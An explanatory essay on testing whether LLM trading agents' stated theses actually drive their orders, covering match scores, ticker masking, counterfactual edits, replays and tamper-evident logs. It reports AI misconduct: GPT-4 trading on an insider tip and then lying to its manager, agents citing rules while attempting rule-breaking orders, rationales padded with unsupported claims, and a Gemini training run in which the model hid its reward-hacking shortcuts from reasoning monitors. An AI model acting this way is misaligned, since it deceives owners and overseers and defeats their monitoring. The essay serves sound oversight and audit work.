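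Where the agent is unsure about its own orders, it can give a range. Suppose 12% of its usual orders are between 4.5% and 5.5% of the account, and 40% are between 3% and 7%. A match on the narrow range earns up to 3.1 bits, and a match on the wide one up to 1.3. If the agent really will stay within 3–7% on 98% of its orders but within 4.5–5.5% on only half of them, then over many orders the wide range scores more:

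- narrow range: 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.12) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.88) = 0.62 bits per order
- wide range: 0.98 × log₂(0.98 / 0.40) + 0.02 × log₂(0.02 / 0.60) = 1.17 bits per order

The agent scores better when it states its actual uncertainty than when it gives a falsely precise prediction. But a range of 0–20% that covered 95% of its usual orders would still get almost no credit.

Numbers shouldn't replace the text entirely, because vague language can contain information that numbers leave out. In *Vague Knowledge*, Xiao and Zang (2025) found that the tone of stock analysts' reports predicted errors in the analysts' own numerical forecasts and later revisions to those forecasts. The link was stronger when the language was vaguer and when uncertainty was higher. For example, if an analyst forecast earnings of $2 a share but wrote gloomily about demand, readers could infer that $2 was probably too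 high.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes that agents making decisions together exchange structured claims that software can check, along with a short explanation. They would base the decision on the claims and use the explanation only as context. A trading test could likewise score the structured claims and keep the explanation for the owner to read.

The form should also have separate entries for "cannot estimate" and "not stated". Kent wanted to reserve the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and objected to phrases like "distinct possibility" because they imply odds without giving any. An agent that writes "cannot estimate" tells its owner something useful, unless it writes this about everything.

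### Blocking untestable orders and charging for blanks

The software could hold back any order without a testable thesis. Every order that goes through could then be scored, but in the example above this would stop 600 of the 1,000 orders, including some good ones. It could also be dangerous if it kept the agent from closing a losing position, so exits that only reduce risk should be exempt.

A size threshold would hold back far fewer orders. The 200 orders of $5,000 make up 93% of the money traded, and 190 of them lack a testable thesis. The software could hold back those 190 and ask the agent to try again, while small trades continued as before. The agent might respond by splitting a $5,000 order into fifty $100 orders, so the threshold should apply to the agent's daily total in each instrument.

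A milder remedy is to let the order through but penalize "not stated" in the score. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes a trial of a similar approach in hospitals, where software asked doctors to justify antibiotics for illnesses that don't normally need them. If a doctor left the field blank, the software wrote "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" in the patient's record, where colleagues could see it.

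*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reviewed a pilot study, which found no significant effect, and a larger trial, in which inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more than in the comparison group. The doctors may have responded because they cared what their colleagues thought, and we can't assume that a language model would respond the same way. A visible record of blanks would still help the agent's owner.

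The simplest penalty for vagueness is to count every untestable order as a failure, as Hong and Roth do when they calculate overall accuracy. The agent with 380 matches in 1,000 orders would then score 38%. This removes any benefit from being vague, but it gives the same score to an agent that contradicts its text on the other 620 orders and one that is merely vague on most of them. It is better to report the match rate and coverage separately, and to give blank fields zero bits.

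A heavier penalty for omissions could also make the scores less meaningful. An agent that loses points for leaving the size blank can copy the size from the order it is about to send, and the resulting match isn't evidence about the thesis. It is safer to penalize only a missing horizon or invalidation condition, because the agent can't copy those from the current order and whatever it writes will limit what it can do later.

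## What does a score show about why the agent traded?

A high match rate shows that we can predict an agent's orders from its text, but not that the agent sent those orders for the reasons it gave. A low match rate doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong.

### Why a match doesn't prove the reason

Suppose an agent writes, "Ethereum has strong momentum, so I will put 5% of the account into it," and then does so. Perhaps the momentum led it to buy. Or perhaps it favoured ethereum for some other reason, such as its name or its place on a list, and wrote a momentum story to go with the purchase. If text and order agree 98% of the time in both cases, a match does nothing to separate the two explanations:

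log₂(0.98 / 0.98) = 0 bits

Even a thousand such matches provide no evidence about why the agent traded. Later orders can provide a little, because an agent that invented the momentum story may well keep its ethereum after the momentum has gone.

Scheurer and colleagues published the best-known example in 2023. In their experiment, GPT-4 played a trader under pressure and received an insider tip. As Ren, Zhang and colleagues recount in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), GPT-4 usually acted on the tip and then gave its manager a different explanation. Telling it in the strongest terms not to trade illegally made such trades very rare but did not eliminate them. GPT-4 is an old model, so these results are a poor guide to how often today's agents would do this.

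Such an order can match its stated thesis perfectly. Suppose the tip is that another firm is about to buy the company, and the agent tells its manager, "Demand in this sector is strong, so I am buying 1,000 shares today." It then buys 1,000 shares. The direction, instrument, size and timing all match, so the trade scores as well as an honest one. If the operator kept the reasoning trace, the tip might appear there, but a tester who scored only the message to the manager would find nothing wrong.

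### Why a mismatch doesn't prove misconduct

Caps, partial fills, misread rationales and netting between a firm's agents can all make a consistent agent look inconsistent. For example, if one agent decides to sell 300 shares and another decides to buy 200, the firm may send a single order to sell 100. The second agent's purchase never reaches the exchange, so that agent seems to have ignored its plan.

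To find the cause of a mismatch, we can compare four records: the text, the order the model proposed, the order the software sent and the trade that went through. Suppose the text gives a size of 5% of the account, the model proposes 5%, the software sends 3% and only 2% is filled. The proposed order matches the text, and the cap and the shortage of sellers explain the smaller trade. If the text gives 5% and the model proposes 20%, either the order contradicts the text or the extractor misread the text, so someone should read the text.

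Some research systems already keep records like these. The software in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* logs each decision before and after a risk filter that can shrink or block it, then logs any delay, rejection or partial fill. ReguSim, a simulation that Ren and colleagues describe, separately records what an agent writes, the order it attempts, whether the controls block that order and what a surveillance monitor can see. Agents in ReguSim could cite the rules and sound compliant while attempting orders that broke those rules.

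### Hiding the tickers

The most direct evidence about why agents make their trades comes from KTD-FIN, a benchmark published in May 2026 in *From Knowing to Doing*. Its agents trade shares of the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index. They receive prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from these, but no news or company accounts.

Shown real tickers, one model proposed buying more PetroChina (SH601857), which it called a "defensive blue-chip with strong downside protection". When the researchers replaced the tickers with codes and kept the numbers the same, the model did not trade in any of the 25 cases.

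Prices and volumes don't reveal what a company does or how solid it is, so the model must have recognised the ticker and remembered PetroChina from its training. "Defensive blue-chip" could still be a true reason, since the model may have bought the shares because it remembered the company as a safe one. But "strong downside protection" sounds like a reading of the price history, and the model did not buy when it saw the same history without the name. An owner who thought the agent was analysing prices would have been wrong about why it traded, even though the purchase matched its bullish text.

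In two of the benchmark's three modes, the model had market data and kept trading when names and dates were hidden. Its median return was −1.83% with codes and −2.11% with real names in one of these modes, and −3.76% with codes and −3.61% with real names in the other. In the third mode, it got a list of stocks and its account details but no market data, and it held only cash when the list used codes. The paper doesn't specify which mode the 25 cases came from, so we shouldn't conclude from them that the model can't trade without names.

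Names can also make a model trade less. Claude Opus 4.7 placed no orders on 20% of trading days when it saw real names and dates. Without them, that share fell to 2% and its turnover more than tripled.

The model's reasons changed along with the names. With everything visible, it described Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader" and cited a chipmaker's jump on a specific October day. With tickers and dates both hidden, it wrote about ranks, returns and volatility. With only the tickers hidden, it still wrote that one coded stock had strong "fundamental support" and that another had a reasonable valuation. It had no accounts for these companies and no names to help it recall facts about them, so those phrases were probably padding. A tester can look for such padding in any log by checking whether the agent ever received the evidence it cites.

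All of this depends on how well the codes hide the companies. The software gives each stock a code, such as asset_0006, and replaces dates with day numbers. When the agent asks a tool about a code, the software looks up the real stock and puts the code back before returning the answer. It calculates returns and volatility from the real prices, so those figures stay the same. Each stock keeps its code throughout a run, and the software reshuffles the codes between runs.

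To test the mask, the researchers gave ten language models the coded data for 200 combinations of stock and date and asked them to identify both. The best model's first guess at the stock was right 3.0% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. With five guesses, the highest success rate was 10.2%, compared with about 1.7% for random guessing. No model both identified the stock within five guesses and came within seven trading days of the correct date more than 1.5% of the time.

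The mask therefore works well but not perfectly. A trading agent also sees the same code day after day, which may give it more information than these models had.

### Changing the thesis and running the agent again

Masking is one of several ways to test a stated reason by experiment. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a process in which the prompt influences the written reasoning, and the reasoning determines the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt also affects the answer without going through the written reasoning. For a trading agent, these experiments test whether the market data led to the thesis and the thesis led to the order, or whether something in the prompt led straight to the order.

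Three experiments can help to answer it:

- Edit the thesis. Keep the prices and account data the same, change "ethereum will rise" to "ethereum will fall", and let the agent continue from there. If it still buys, the thesis probably had little effect.
- Remove the cited evidence. If the agent cites a surge in trading volume, replace the volume figures with ordinary ones. It should become less likely to buy.
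- Change something the agent didn't cite. Move ethereum from the top of the list to the bottom, or give it a code. If the order changes, the rationale left out something that mattered.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) formalises the first experiment. It replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and has the agent regenerate every later step. *TriEx* (2026), which studies agents playing games, changes the numbers that record an agent's beliefs about the other players and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. A trading version could change a stated probability from 0.60 to 0.40 and check whether the agent still buys at $0.50.

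These experiments need two controls. Models vary from run to run, so *TriEx* compares the effect of each edit with the ordinary variation between reruns. Any edit might also disturb the model, even one that changes nothing important. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) therefore includes a placebo, which is an edit that preserves the meaning. Here are some invented results for two agents that both wrote a bullish thesis:

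| Version of the thesis | Agent A buys | Agent B buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 28 of 30 runs | 28 of 30 runs |
| Reworded, same meaning | 27 of 30 runs | 20 of 30 runs |
| Reversed | 9 of 30 runs | 18 of 30 runs |

Reversing agent A's thesis cut its purchases by 60 percentage points more than rewording it did, with a margin of error of about 20 points, so the thesis clearly affects its orders. For agent B the difference is only 7 points, which could easily be chance. Without the reworded thesis as a placebo, we would have seen agent B's purchases fall from 28 to 18 and wrongly attributed the drop to the thesis.

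A thesis can influence an agent's orders even when editing it doesn't change them. If an agent has two reasons to buy and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing, so the tester should also try removing both. The agent may also correct an edited thesis that contradicts the prices in its prompt, as a careful trader would.

The edit can also come too late in the reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that reasoning has little influence on the answer once the model has committed to one. In the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, the model's preferred move usually settled long before it appeared in the text. Editing the sentence "so I will buy" may therefore leave the order unchanged, even if the analysis three paragraphs earlier determined the trade.

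A cruder test is to stop asking the agent for a rationale and see whether its orders change. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* did this for choices between risky options. Four of the reasoning models it tested, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose in much the same way whether or not they had to explain themselves. The explanations they were asked for probably described their choices rather than helping to make them, although the models may still have reasoned privately first.

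Asking an agent why it made a suspicious trade gives only weak evidence of its reason. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this kind of questioning by inserting a hint into a model's own reasoning, checking whether the answer changed, and then asking the model about it. The hints changed the answers, but the models' replies did not acknowledge this.

*RFEval* (2026) defines faithful reasoning by both consistency and causation. The text and the answer must take the same side throughout, and inserting contrary reasoning must change either the reasoning that follows or the answer. A match rate covers only the first requirement.

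### What the experiments have found

Research on question answering gives good reason to distrust models' explanations of their own answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), models used hints in their prompts without disclosing them. Young's comparison of judging methods, described earlier, shows that the measured rate of disclosure depends on what counts as disclosure. In finance, Ren and colleagues describe a study of classification tasks in which the inputs that models said mattered did not match the ones that drove their answers.

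The most useful recent experiment involves a decision similar to those in trading. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four models decide whether to check a safety report before launching a product. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and checking the report sometimes reduced the score too. The models explained each choice in a few sentences.

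In almost all of their explanations, the models weighed expected gains against losses, yet Claude Opus 4.8 checked the report 96% of the time and o3 only 48%. A reader couldn't have told from the kind of reason given which model checked more often.

Tafveez then took cases in which a model had declined to check, changed one input and ran the model again:

| Change to the prompt | Decisions that changed | Explanations that mentioned it |
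| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed the cost of checking | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| Raised the chance of a problem to 70% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 30% | 92–97% |
| Mentioned a report that might exist, instead of scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |

The explanations were accurate about cost but misleading about probability, which Sonnet nearly always mentioned and seldom acted on. They also often left out how the prompt presented the evidence, which changed at least about half of the decisions. Tafveez deliberately chose cases where an edit could matter, with only 25 per model for the change in presentation, so these rates don't show how often each factor matters in general. Changes in numbers are also easier to mention than changes in presentation.

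Trading agents may leave out reasons that affect their trades and give reasons that don't. The Hyperliquid agents' rationales could easily omit their preference for displayed coins, and an agent could mention volatility before every trade without ever adjusting its leverage. To detect these faults, we have to change the list of displayed coins and see whether the agent trades different ones, and change the volatility it sees and check whether its leverage changes.

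Reading an agent's stated reasoning more carefully can't show why it traded. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that stated reasoning is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer if targeted changes to the reasoning rarely alter the answer. If such changes reliably alter the answer, the reasoning is more plausibly connected to the decision.

An agent's stated reason for a trade can be faithful and still be a bad reason to trade. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that went ahead with a purchase because "only three" allocations were left that quarter. The agent reported its reason faithfully, but the seller had made up the claim. In a pricing experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

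### When the score becomes a training target

If a developer rewards an agent for placing orders that match its stated thesis, the score may become weaker evidence of why the agent traded. Suppose 100 of the agent's 1,000 orders contradict the thesis stated for them. The agent could raise its match rate from 90% to 100% by changing either those orders or their stated theses. If the developer also rewards profit, changing the theses is easier because it leaves the profitable trades alone.

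Something similar happened at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a reward without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% at the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have thought it was cheating less.

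In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and not part of any production model's training, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the direction of the effect is what we would expect.

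Some models may adapt to this pressure more easily than others. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning. Such a model could probably learn to write rationales that match its orders without changing how it trades.

Training can also raise a score by making the agent claim less. In *Loyal Agents*, trained models scored 90–99% on a measure of faithfulness, but the average number of reasons they gave per answer fell from 3.35–3.70 before training to 2.33–2.85 after. The researchers found that the models had become better at choosing evidence, but that part of the gain came from leaving out claims they couldn't support. A trading agent could raise its score the same way by leaving out its horizon and its invalidation condition, so a tester should watch coverage closely after any training.

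Some trading models already learn from rewards that shape their text. Trading-R1, for example, learned to write structured investment theses and turn them into trades. Ren and colleagues argue that the reasoning of such models is not a record of how they decided.

The safest policy is to use the match rate only for monitoring, not for training. Even then, a developer who tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the highest match rate is optimizing for that score, though less strongly than training would. It helps to hold back some causal tests and never use their results to choose a model or prompt.

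### How to prove intent

A compliance officer can take a good score with good coverage as a sign that an agent's rationales are worth reading, because they predict what it will do. The score doesn't show that any particular trade was proper. A mismatch is a reason to check the records, though most mismatches will have innocent explanations if real problems are rare.

In a suspected insider trade, a log showing that the tip was in the agent's prompt before it bought could matter more than anything the agent wrote, because the American rule described earlier depends on awareness. Replaying the decision with and without the tip can add evidence about the cause. If the agent buys in 28 of 30 runs with the tip and in 3 of 30 without it, the tip caused the trade, even if the agent's rationale is only about sector demand. It is less clear how a court would apply an awareness test if no person at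 the firm had seen the tip.

Spoofing is harder to prove because it depends on an intent to cancel. With conventional software, prosecutors can examine what the programmer built. In *United States v. Coscia*, a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. His software placed large orders and cancelled them if they began to fill. The programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for, and the trading records showed the software following this pattern thousands of times.

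A language-model agent may have no line of code that makes it cancel orders, so investigators could look at its owner's instructions instead. An instruction such as "Keep large offers up until my bids fill, then pull them" would be damning. Investigators could also replay the moments when a large order was about to fill. A trader who wants to sell 500 shares would let the order fill, so an agent that cancels in 29 of 30 replays has a policy of avoiding those sales, whatever its stated rationale.

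That still doesn't prove anyone's intent. Courts look for intent in people and companies, not in software, so the question largely depends on what the owner asked for, what they knew and whether they ignored warnings. An owner who never mentioned cancelling orders and never saw the pattern is in a very different position from one who read about it every day. Intent is also not the only basis for responsibility. Ren and colleagues note that ESMA holds firms fully responsible for the algorithms they use, including those built by other companies.

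The defence may also want to cite the agent's text as evidence of an honest change of mind, such as "I cancelled because new data changed my view". That claim deserves the same tests. The investigator can check whether the new data arrived before the cancellation and whether the agent still cancels when the data is removed. If the developer trained the agent to produce rationales that match its orders, an explanation that fits them should count for less.

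Replays are good evidence only if the investigator runs the same model with the same settings. Companies that host models update them, sometimes without the trading firm's involvement. Results also vary on identical inputs. *Replayable Financial Agents*, by Ren and colleagues, describes more than 4,700 reruns in which frontier models repeated themselves only 50–96% of the time. An investigator therefore needs many replays of each decision, and the firm must have kept a version of the model that still runs.

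### What tamper-evident logs add

An ordinary log is only as trustworthy as the people who can edit it. A tamper-evident log makes edits visible, though it doesn't prevent them. For each entry, a program calculates a short code called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each new entry includes the previous entry's hash, so if someone rewrites Monday's rationale, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry.

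Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from Monday onwards. To prevent this, the firm can regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, who doesn't need to see the rationales.

This matters most for timing. The agent in the example changed its plan at 9:07, after the company cut its forecast, and sold at 9:08. If the auditor received a hash covering the new plan at 9:07, the firm could not have added the plan after the sale. A firm that sends a hash only once a day could still rewrite the morning's entries in the afternoon, before sending it.

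The log also has to contain what a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision. Ren and colleagues list five items: the inputs and their times, the reasoning, a link from the order to the intention behind it, the model's version and settings, and any human involvement. None of the studies they reviewed recorded all five, and the most complete recorded three.

In their invented example, an agent reads a false headline on day 1 about an upgrade to Nvidia's stock and records in its memory that the company has good prospects. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. The second purchase can match its rationale perfectly even if the rationale never mentions the headline. A reviewer could trace the purchase back to the false news only with a record of what entered the agent's memory and when the agent read it. The agent's records also show 3,000 shares while the broker's statement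 shows 2,800, so the reviewer needs records from outside the firm as well.

A tamper-evident log proves what the agent wrote and when, but not that it was true. It would have preserved the false explanation in Scheurer and colleagues' experiment. It also can't protect text that never reaches it. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, the software that rewrote some rationales to fit the action also left 16.2% of decisions without an explanation when other agents could see the rationales. A log that started after that step would have recorded the replacements as originals. The firm should record the model's raw output before any other program can change it, and check that every order in the exchange's records has an entry in the log.
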